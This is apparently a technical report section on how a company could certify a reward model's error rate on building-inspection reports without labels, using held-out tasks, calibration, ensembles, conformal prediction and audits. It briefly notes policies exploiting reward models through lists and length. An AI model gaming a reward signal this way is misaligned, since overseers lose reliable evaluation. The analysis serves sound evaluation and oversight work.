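Mathematics and programming problems have right answers, but the inspection company needs a model of expert preferences. The closest evidence comes from work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model trained on good labels produces the labels used to train a larger one. The small model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Leike reported that in experiments at OpenAI, the large models clearly outperformed the small ones that supervised them on ordinary language tasks, but barely outperformed them on reward modelling.

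Those experiments used similar data for training and testing. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had the teacher label images with kinds of corruption that were not in its training data. For 11 of 19 kinds, the student ended up worse than the teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in reward models.

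The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each reward model was trained on one source dataset and tested on all three in its group. The teacher trained on half of the source data with the original labels, then labelled the other half for the student. This was repeated with two pairs of models, Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 1.7 and 8 billion. No examples from the other datasets were used for training or for choosing settings.

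Write A_w(S, E) for the accuracy of a weak teacher trained on dataset S and tested on dataset E, and A_m(S, E) for its student. With T as a dataset that neither trained on, the study reports three measures:

- Weak-to-strong raw gain = A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S), the student's improvement over its teacher on the source data.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain = A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T), the same improvement on the new data.
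- Net transfer score = the out-of-distribution gain − max(0, A_w(S, S) − A_m(S, S)), which subtracts any ground the student lost on the source data.

Some gains disappeared on new data. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. When the team added a loss term that favours confident predictions, the Qwen student gained 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless. Le and colleagues call the standard methods fragile, although the plain student at least matched its teacher in 23 of the 24 transfers. Beating a weak teacher is a low standard, and accuracy matters more for certification. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, with a last row for comparison.

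| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher, original labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| 8B student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| 8B student, teacher's labels, with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| 8B model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| 8B model, original labels from the test dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The team's remedy is anchoring, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is λ times the average squared distance between the student's final-layer activations on a response and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It makes training less likely to overwrite general features with ones that suit only the source data. The team chose λ on HelpSteer3 validation data and used the same value in every other experiment. Anchoring was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other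 methods, but it sometimes failed. For example, an anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the company, which trained its reward model on human labels and has no weak teacher. Even with the original labels, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. The average shortfall over all 24 transfers was 5.2 points. Weak labels added another 1.15 points for the plain student and 0.23 for the anchored one, so anchoring removed most of the loss from weak labels but left the larger loss from transfer.

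The shortfall also varied widely. It averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, and in four harmlessness cases a model trained on another dataset beat the one trained on the test dataset. The Llama model trained on RAIL's own labels was 91 per cent accurate on that dataset, close to the company's 94 per cent on advice. It scored 96 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 70 per cent on Anthropic Harmless. Much of the drop to 70 per cent comes from the dataset's difficulty, since a model trained on Anthropic Harmless reached only 73 per cent. But the company's accuracy threshold is the same however difficult the task.

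The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules all at once, so the experiments can't separate covariate shift from concept shift.

### What K held-out tasks can certify

Suppose the company tests its reward model on K held-out tasks and takes the highest error rate among them as its bound for inspection reports. The bound is valid if the reports are exchangeable with the held-out tasks, which means that before the test, every ordering of the K + 1 error rates is equally likely. Each task then has the same chance of being the worst. Ignoring ties, the chance that the reports are worse than every held-out task is

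1 / (K + 1)

The chance that the reports have a higher error rate than every held-out task is 20 per cent with 4 held-out tasks and 10 per cent with 9. The company wants 95 per cent confidence, so it needs 19 tasks to reduce this chance to 5 per cent. A million labelled pairs from 4 tasks would still give only 80 per cent confidence, because confidence depends on the number of tasks, not the number of pairs. The calculation requires no assumption about how error rates vary from task to task, but the bound is the highest held-out error rate, so a single bad task can make it loose. With 39 tasks, the company could use the second-highest error rate instead, since the chance that the reports rank among the worst two of 40 is also 5 per cent.

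This treats each task's error rate as known, but the company would have to estimate it from a sample. To allow for sampling error, the company can split the 5 per cent risk in two. With 39 tasks, the chance that the error rate on the reports is higher than on every one of the tasks is 2.5 per cent, which leaves 2.5 per cent for sampling error. If the company has 400 labelled pairs for each task and the worst task shows 24 errors, the upper limit on that task's error rate, at 97.5 per cent confidence, is about 8.8 per cent. The reward model would pass, and the test would have used 15,600 human judgements.

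The certificate would apply only to the reward model that was tested. If the company added the 39 tasks to the training data, it would probably get a better reward model, but the new model would not be certified. The company would also lose the guarantee if it tried several reward models and kept the one with the lowest worst-case error, because its choice would depend on the held-out tasks but not on the reports.

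### Why exchangeability is hard to defend

The tasks without human judgements are not a random sample. The company has judgements of everyday advice because ordinary people can give them cheaply, and none of inspection reports because surveyors charge by the hour. The expertise that makes a task expensive to judge may also make it hard for a reward model. If a surveyor could pick inspection reports out of the 20 tasks as the one where the reward model was likely to be least accurate, the company could hardly claim that every ordering of the tasks by accuracy was equally likely.

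Dividing the existing data more finely doesn't help. The company could split its advice into 19 topics and reach the required number in an afternoon, but the topics would share the same annotators and format, and much the same standard of a good answer. They would be exchangeable with a twentieth topic of advice. In the results from Clymer and colleagues, a tester who had seen only transfers between school subjects would have had little warning of the failures on misconceptions and disobedience. If people supplied all the labels, the tests may also fail to distinguish a reward model that tracks the truth from one that predicts what people approve of.

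The company can make the assumption easier to defend by deliberately choosing difficult held-out tasks, because the bound still holds if the inspection reports are no more likely than the average held-out task to have the highest error rate. It might use vehicle inspections, medical referral letters and legal opinions that specialists have already compared, along with tasks that test for known weaknesses, such as scoring reassuring answers too highly. A harder set makes the bound more credible but also raises the highest error rate, so a reward model that is good enough for inspection reports may fail the test.

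### Tasks at graded distances

A tester can also order held-out tasks by their distance from the training data and see how the error rate changes. GENIES includes several shifts of this type, such as training on easy problems and testing on hard ones, or training on comparisons between bad answers and testing on comparisons between good ones. The company might find an error rate of 6 per cent on one-page advice, 7 per cent on four-page guides and 8 per cent on seven-page guides. Extending a straight line through these points gives 9 per cent for a ten-page report, just within the bar.

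This replaces exchangeability with the assumption that the trend continues, which also requires the right measure of distance. Length is an obvious candidate, and the figures from Le and colleagues allow a rough check. They cover six training datasets, two model families and two test datasets. The test dataset whose preferred responses differed more in length from the training dataset's had the larger shortfall in only 4 of 12 comparisons, fewer than expected from guessing. In the mathematics tests by Canavan and colleagues, rewriting a solution in another tense did almost no harm, while one character's agreement did a great deal of harm, and few people would have ranked those changes by distance in advance.

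A graded test is therefore better for rejecting a reward model than for certifying one. If the error had reached 12 per cent on the seven-page guides, the company would have had good reason to reject the model for ten-page reports before paying a surveyor to read one.

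## Uncertainty calibration: relying on the reward model's own confidence

A reward model's confidence is available for all 50,000 of the company's pairs of inspection reports, whereas held-out tasks test the model on something else. This confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scored report is better, and it ranges from 50 to 100 per cent. If choices made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level, then the average confidence, which the company can compute without any labels, equals the expected accuracy.

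Suppose the average confidence is 89.8 per cent. The company should then expect about 5,100 mistakes, slightly more than the 5,000 it can tolerate. If it sets aside the 6,500 pairs with confidence below 70 per cent, it should expect about 2,600 mistakes (6 per cent) among the other 43,500. It could leave the pairs it set aside out of training, or pay surveyors to judge them.

Chance matters little with so many pairs. If mistakes are independent, their number will rarely differ from the expected 5,100 by more than about 130. Nearly all the risk comes from assuming that the reward model's confidence matches how often it is right.

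### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of that match is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts labelled pairs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The table shows the results of applying this to 2,000 held-out pairs of advice. The last column shows how the 50,000 pairs of inspection reports are distributed across the same bins.

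| Confidence | Advice pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Report pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 62% | 60% | 2 | 6,500 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 82% | 80% | 2 | 11,000 |
| 90–100% | 1,600 | 98% | 98.75% | 0.75 | 32,500 |

The three bins contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, so the calibration error on advice is 1 percentage point. Average confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, and here confidence averages 93.8 per cent and accuracy is 94 per cent. The company can't fill in the accuracy column for inspection reports, because that would require surveyors' judgements.

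A reward model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help the company find doubtful pairs. If it were right about 94 per cent of advice pairs and had 94 per cent confidence in every choice, its calibration error on advice would be zero, but the company couldn't use its confidence to decide which choices to check. An accurate reward model can also be badly calibrated. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but a difference of 1.2 becomes 2.4 and the confidence rises from 77 to 92 per cent. Developers often correct such distortions by temperature scaling, which divides every score difference by a constant chosen on labelled data. The company can choose a constant that works for advice, but it may be wrong for reports.

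### Noisy preferences and missing data

A reward model can give a confidence of 50 per cent for two reasons. If two answers about a carpet stain are equally good and half of all annotators would choose each, a model that has learned this perfectly will give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, and more data will not remove it. The model may also give 50 per cent because its training data didn't cover the subject. For example, surveyors might all prefer the same one of two reports on damp in a timber-framed house, but a model with no training data on such damp couldn't have learned their preference. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more labels would reduce it.

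A single reward model produces one probability, which doesn't separate the two. Several models trained in slightly different ways can help. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition. Let Y be 1 if response A is the right choice and 0 otherwise, let X be the pair, and let θ be the model's parameters, which vary over the models that fit the data. Then

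Var(Y | X) = Var_θ[E(Y | X, θ)] + E_θ[Var(Y | X, θ)]

The first term measures disagreement between models and is epistemic. The second is the noise within each model, averaged across models, and is aleatoric. If two models both give A a probability of 50 per cent, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If one gives A 95 per cent and the other 5 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent and the variance is still 0.25, but disagreement accounts for 0.2025 of it.

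On a new task, epistemic uncertainty is the greater worry. A single reward model may assign 95 per cent confidence to an unfamiliar pair of outputs merely because it has extended a pattern from its training data.

### Estimating what the model has not learned

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The mean of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so models that rank every response alike could still appear to disagree if one scores them all higher by a constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

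Training many full-sized models is expensive, so *RewardUQ* compares four cheaper methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, all reading the same internal representation from one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are compact sets of changes to the weights throughout the language model.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the representation 20 times and records how much the reward varies.
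- A Bayesian last layer, which replaces the single best set of final weights with a probability distribution over the weights that fit the data.

The Bayesian method needs only one model. If z is the language model's representation of a response, the reward is θ·z and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is a small constant. H is large in directions along which the training pairs often differed. If 10,000 pairs differed by one unit in some direction, the uncertainty about a response one unit along it is about 0.01. If only four pairs did, the uncertainty is about 0.5.

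Each method then puts an interval of r ± βu around the score r, with β setting the width. Suppose report A scores 2.1 ± 0.3 and report B scores 0.9 ± 0.3. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of A counts as confident. The probability that A is better is 77 per cent, with a range of 65 to 86 per cent.

The team trained the reward models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on the first RewardBench. They built some on general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others on models with up to 8 billion parameters that other developers had already tuned for reward modelling on 26 million pairs. The main measure rewarded confident correct choices and penalised confident mistakes.

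The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that use a frozen representation gained most from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

All four methods had similar calibration. The team chose settings with a calibration error of at most 5 points on validation data from the first dataset, and on RewardBench the error typically stayed below 10 points. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to label next. But 10 points is the company's entire tolerance, and RewardBench resembles ordinary preference data far more closely than building-inspection reports do.

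### Ensembles whose members share errors

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models reveals a mistake only if some members avoid it. To find out how often they do, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully.

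On held-out source data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of about a point or less. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and each tended to overrate the responses that the others ranked highest.

Ensembles of five reward models therefore worked better when each member was pretrained separately. In best-of-N selection at the largest model size, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for the average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high.

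Even the more diverse ensembles shared faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

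Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs with several output layers on a shared network, ensembles of low-rank adapters (which one comparison found more effective against reward exploitation), and single reward models made by averaging the parameters of several. Other designs combine specialised sub-networks within one model. These designs usually start from one pretrained model, as do both ensembles in *RewardUQ*, so they lose the diversity that comes from using different pretrained models, which helped most in 2023.

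The inspection company's ensemble members also all learn from the same advice labels, which changing the random seed does not vary. If annotators preferred the reassuring answer about the crack above the window, every member will probably learn to prefer it too. The ensemble would then be confident and unanimous about an answer that a surveyor would judge wrong.

### Overconfidence on harder problems

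Process reward models score individual reasoning steps, so their confidence on unfamiliar tasks can be checked in detail. Many users read the score of a partial solution as the probability that the policy will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know* by having the policy finish each partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeded.

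They found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open model, usually overestimated the probability of success. To correct this, they replaced its output layer with one that predicts several percentiles of that probability, trained on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, before and after the correction. MATH500 resembles the data used for the correction, while the AIME competition problems are harder and differ from that data.

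| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

On MATH500, the error was largest for the weakest policy, Llama-3.2-1B. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which policy continues the solution, and the reward model has no information about that. On AIME, the ordering was roughly reversed, but this result depends on the measure. When Park and colleagues weighted every confidence bin equally, Llama-3.2-1B again had the largest error, at 49 points.

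Some of the low calibration errors on AIME after the correction are easy to achieve. Llama-3.2-1B solves fewer than one AIME problem in 200, so a reward model that predicts failure almost everywhere will have a tiny calibration error. Errors of 13 to 40 points remained after the correction when each bin had equal weight.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), a follow-up, tested the same reward model on AIME and found larger errors, of 56 to 77 points before correction. The paper's version of the 2025 correction left errors of 42 to 55 points. Its own method, which uses the reward model's internal state to learn a mapping from raw scores to a full distribution of success probabilities, left errors of 9 to 42 points. The two papers report different errors even for the uncorrected model, so the exact figures depend on how one runs the test. In both,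 however, the uncorrected confidence was badly wrong on the unfamiliar problems.

This overconfidence leads to bad decisions. Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions, up to 64, a policy should attempt for each MATH500 problem. With the raw scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per problem and reached 23 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent when it made all 64. With corrected scores, it reached 46 per cent using about two-thirds of the attempts.

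The inspection company's reward model evaluates finished reports, so it doesn't have to predict what a policy will do next. But the correction for process reward models relied on a program that could check final answers, and the company has no such program for inspection reports.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

If the reward model's confidence is distorted, its average will be wrong, but the share of low-confidence pairs may still be informative. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on this idea, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The company would apply it as follows.

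1. Measure the error rate on labelled source pairs. For advice it is 6 per cent, or 120 of 2,000 pairs.
2. Find the confidence threshold t below which exactly 6 per cent of the source pairs fall. Say this is 72 per cent.
3. Count the target pairs with confidence below t. Suppose there are 7,000 among the 50,000 pairs of reports, or 14 per cent.
4. Take that share as the predicted error rate. The prediction is 14 per cent, so the reward model fails the company's bar.

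The pairs below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. On advice, the model ranked 60 of the 100 least confident pairs correctly. The method only matches the number of pairs below the threshold to the number of errors on the source task, and assumes that the same threshold will match them on the target task.

Other methods predict a lower error on the same data. Average confidence predicted 10.2 per cent, and applying the accuracy of each advice bin to the report pairs in that bin would give 10.4 per cent. The second prediction would be correct if a given confidence corresponded to the same accuracy on both tasks. ATC is more pessimistic here, at 14 per cent, which helps if the reward model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar material. Temperature scaling does not change ATC's prediction, because doubling every score would also move the threshold.

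Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on image classifiers, along with a small language model that classified reviews and comments. On most shifts, ATC's prediction was within a few points of the true accuracy. For ImageNet photographs collected in new ways, its average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On Amazon reviews, the errors were 1.6 and 2.4 points. Both methods did much worse when the categories stayed the same but the test images showed kinds of animal or object absent from training. ATC's average error was then 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 for average confidence.

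Inspection reports are a new kind of document, so the last comparison is probably the most relevant. If the estimate were off by 7 points in either direction, the true error could be anywhere from 7 to 21 per cent, and the company could neither accept nor reject the reward model.

A simplified model in the same paper helps explain when ATC works. In it, a classifier relies partly on a feature that determines the answer and partly on one that merely tends to accompany it, as neat formatting might accompany a good report. ATC is exact if the only change is how often the second feature accompanies the right answer. But if the range of the first feature narrows, ATC overestimates accuracy. This could easily happen with inspection reports if the two drafts in each pair are closer in quality than two pieces of advice usually are.

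The method also cannot detect concept shift. If surveyors would reverse the reward model's choice in a tenth of the 43,000 pairs above the threshold, that could add 4,300 mistakes without changing any confidence, and the prediction would still be 14 per cent. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate target accuracy from such data without assumptions about the shift.

### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

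ATC gives the company an estimate without a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides one under stated assumptions. For each pair, it produces a set containing A, B or both, and the set includes the right choice with a probability that the user picks in advance. For 95 per cent, the procedure is:

1. For each of the 2,000 labelled advice pairs, compute V, which is 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice.
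2. Multiply 0.95 by 2,001 and round up, which gives 1,901. Sort the values of V and let q be the 1,901st smallest. Say q is 0.60.
3. For a new pair, include each response whose V would be at most q if it were the right choice. Here, that means each response with a probability of at least 40 per cent.

If the reward model splits a pair 77 to 23, the set contains one response, and if it splits the pair 55 to 45, the set contains both. If the new pair is exchangeable with the 2,000 pairs, its V is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,001 values, so it exceeds q at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds however badly calibrated the reward model is.

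The guarantee covers all pairs together. A set with both responses can't be wrong, so if half the pairs got such a set, an overall error rate of 5 per cent could mean 10 per cent among the others. Certified abstention controls the error rate among those others, given human labels for calibration. The company also wants to know the share of mistakes in its whole batch. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) extends conformal methods to averages over many unjudged points, even when these outnumber the labelled ones.

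Inspection reports are not exchangeable with advice. For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to source pairs that resemble the target. Let w(x) be how many times more common an input x is in the target task than in the source tasks. For a new input x, source pair i receives the weight

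p_i = w(X_i) / [Σ w(X_j) + w(x)]

and the remaining weight, w(x) / [Σ w(X_j) + w(x)], goes to an infinite value of V, which stands in for the new pair's unknown one. The threshold q is now the point below which 95 per cent of the total weight lies.

One can estimate w by training a classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability p of coming from the target, w(x) is proportional to p / (1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, resampled to create a shift. Ordinary conformal intervals, meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, did so only 82.2 per cent of the time. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8 per cent of the time with the correct weights and 91.0 per cent with estimated weights.

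Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups. Suppose 1,900 of the advice pairs are short and 100 are long, while 95 per cent of the target pairs are long. Each long advice pair gets a weight of 19 and each short one about 0.05. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 111, so the company's 2,000 labels are about as informative as 111 labels from the target mix.

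Now suppose that every target pair is long and only m of the advice pairs are. The short pairs get no weight, and the infinite value gets 1 / (m + 1) of the total. With two long pairs, that is a third. Because this is more than 5 per cent, q is infinite and every set contains both responses. The sets always include the right choice, but they don't show which response it is. The company needs at least 19 long pairs to avoid this, by the same calculation as for the 19 held-out tasks in a transfer test.

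Real inspection reports would probably have no counterpart among the advice. A classifier could tell a ten-page survey from a paragraph about carpets every time, so p would be 1 and w infinite. In the aerofoil experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so the team capped its estimates at 0.99 and 0.01. The same cap wouldn't help the company, because each report pair would get a weight of 99 and each advice pair about 0.01, leaving 83 per cent of the total weight on the infinite value.

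The standard method also assumes that the target inputs don't depend on the source data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers cases where they do. This could happen if the company used its advice labels to train the policy that writes the reports.

The company could compute the weights from something on which the tasks do overlap, such as the reward model's confidence. Many sets would then contain a single response. But the guarantee would hold only if confidence had the same relation to accuracy in both tasks. When the model was 90 per cent confident, for example, it would have to be as likely to choose correctly between two surveys as between two paragraphs of advice.

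## Spot-check audits: buying a few human labels on the target task

In a spot-check audit, the company draws some of its 50,000 pairs of inspection reports at random, pays surveyors to pick the better report in each, and counts how often the reward model disagrees with them. The pairs come from the target task, so the count includes mistakes due to both covariate shift and concept shift. The company doesn't need to assume anything about how advice relates to surveys, but it has to trust the surveyors, who can be mistaken or misled.

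Advocates of audits accept that the target task starts without labels, but propose collecting some. If a surveyor needs half an hour to judge each pair, 200 pairs take 100 hours. By comparison, the transfer test with 39 held-out tasks used 15,600 human judgements, and its result still depended on exchangeability.

### How many judgements a certificate takes

If the reward model's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent, so

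n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a 10 per cent bar the formula gives 28.4, so the company needs 29 pairs without an error. A 1 per cent bar takes 299 pairs and a 0.1 per cent bar takes 2,995. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 29 pairs would also be enough for five million reports.

An audit of 29 pairs is cheap, but a good reward model will usually fail it. One with a true error rate of 6 per cent would get all 29 right only about one time in six. A larger audit can allow some errors. Suppose surveyors judge 200 pairs and the reward model gets 12 wrong. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate p at which 12 or fewer errors would occur exactly 5 per cent of the time:

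Σ C(200, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i = 0 to 12

The solution is about 9.5 per cent, so the reward model passes. With 13 errors, the bound would have been 10.1 per cent and the model would have failed. A reward model with a true error rate of 6 per cent averages 12 errors in 200 pairs and passes this audit only 58 per cent of the time. With 500 pairs, the company could allow 38 errors, and the same model would pass about 94 per cent of the time. The company should choose the number of pairs before it sees any results.

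Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, based on the normal distribution, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. Under this formula, a reward model with 14 errors would pass the 200-pair audit, so a model with a true error rate of 10 per cent would pass 9 per cent of the time, not 5. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulated tests of 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. When a model makes no errors, the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for ordinary reporting. The Clopper–Pearson bound is better suited to a certificate because its confidence never falls below the stated level, whatever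 the true error rate is.

### Several pairs from one inspection job

These calculations assume that the company draws each pair separately from the whole batch. A surveyor has to study a building's photographs and notes before judging any report on it, so it's cheaper to have her judge several pairs from the same job. Suppose the company picks 25 jobs at random and has surveyors judge 8 pairs from each. That also makes 200 pairs, but if the reward model handles damp in old cellars badly, it may get all 8 pairs from one house wrong for the same reason.

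The design effect measures how much information the company loses:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per job, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a job. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reward model gets each job's pairs either all right or all wrong. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 4.5, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. This smaller number is the effective sample size, which *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) uses in the Clopper–Pearson calculation for complex surveys. An observed error rate of 6 per cent then gives an upper bound of about 16 per cent, so the reward model fails.

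Judging more pairs from each job would barely help, because even with 100 pairs from each of the 25 jobs, the effective sample size would still be below 50. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises that the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people in each. If the company took one pair from each of 200 jobs, the effective sample size would be 200, though the surveyors would have more photographs to study.

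Scores on related questions in an AI evaluation can be strongly correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

### Certifying part of the work

A reward model that fails on the whole batch may still be reliable on part of it. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much work an AI judge can take over when its error rate on that work must stay within a set limit, with 95 per cent confidence. The work was to read records of what an AI agent saw and did, called trajectories, and decide whether the agent had completed its task.

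The judge gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of success. The system rejects trajectories at or below a lower threshold as failures and releases those at or above an upper threshold as successes. A person reads the rest. The two automatic decisions can go wrong in different ways, so the team certified them separately:

- Rejection error = P(the agent succeeded | score ≤ lower threshold)
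- Release error = P(the agent failed | score ≥ upper threshold)

The ordinary method tries 40 thresholds and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each as if all trajectories were independent. Among the thresholds whose bounds fall within the error budget, it keeps the one that covers the most work. Each threshold gets one fortieth of the 5 per cent risk, to allow for the number of tests. With a 10 per cent error budget, this raises the smallest error-free sample that can meet the budget from 29 to 64.

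On one test set of 512 trajectories from 32 simple web tasks, the ordinary method certified that 98 per cent of the trajectories could be rejected automatically within a 20 per cent error budget. The team then repeatedly drew 32 tasks at random from the same set, allowing repeats, and recomputed the error. The error exceeded the budget in 17.5 per cent of these resamples, though the method was supposed to keep that figure to 5 per cent. Outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.80, so an unlucky draw of a few tasks could change the error rate a lot.

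The agents failed at 84 per cent of their attempts on this set, so a judge that rejected everything would have stayed within the 20 per cent error budget. Pairs of inspection reports have no such majority answer, because either report may be the better one. The evidence against the ordinary method is also narrow. The method passed the resampling check on the other test sets, and it almost never exceeded its error budget in simulations where the team knew the true error rate.

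Gan and colleagues replaced it with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks:

1. Take a candidate threshold and a set of calibration tasks with trusted labels.
2. Draw the same number of tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the trajectories for each task. Compute the error rate among the trajectories that the threshold would decide.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the error rate that only 1 resample in 800 exceeds. That is the 5 per cent risk divided by 40.
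4. Certify the threshold if this error rate is within the budget. Of the certified thresholds, use the one that covers the most trajectories.

In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the true error exceeded the budget in at most 1 per cent of trials. Two stricter methods, which have exact guarantees for grouped data, certified nothing on any of the seven real test sets. Clopper–Pearson bounds adjusted for the design effect also certified nothing at a 10 per cent budget. The bootstrap's guarantee is only approximate. Like the normal formula, the bootstrap will pass any threshold with no observed errors, however few tasks there are, because it can only resample errors already in the sample.

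The table shows the share of trajectories that the bootstrap certified for automatic rejection at a 10 per cent budget. The judge was a 4-billion-parameter language model, and each row uses its most fully trained version.

| Test set | Test tasks | Correlation within tasks | Agents' success rate | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 84 | 0.25 | 48% | 30% |
| Live websites | 68 | 0.49 | 26% | 59% |
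| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 32 | 0.80 | 16% | 84% |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 32 | 0.81 | 26% | 76% |
| Code repair | 382 | 0.64 | 45% | 0% |
| Terminal sessions | 13 | 0.43 | 34% | 37% (too few tasks) |
| Multilingual code repair | 7 | 0.00 | 24% | 62% (too few tasks) |

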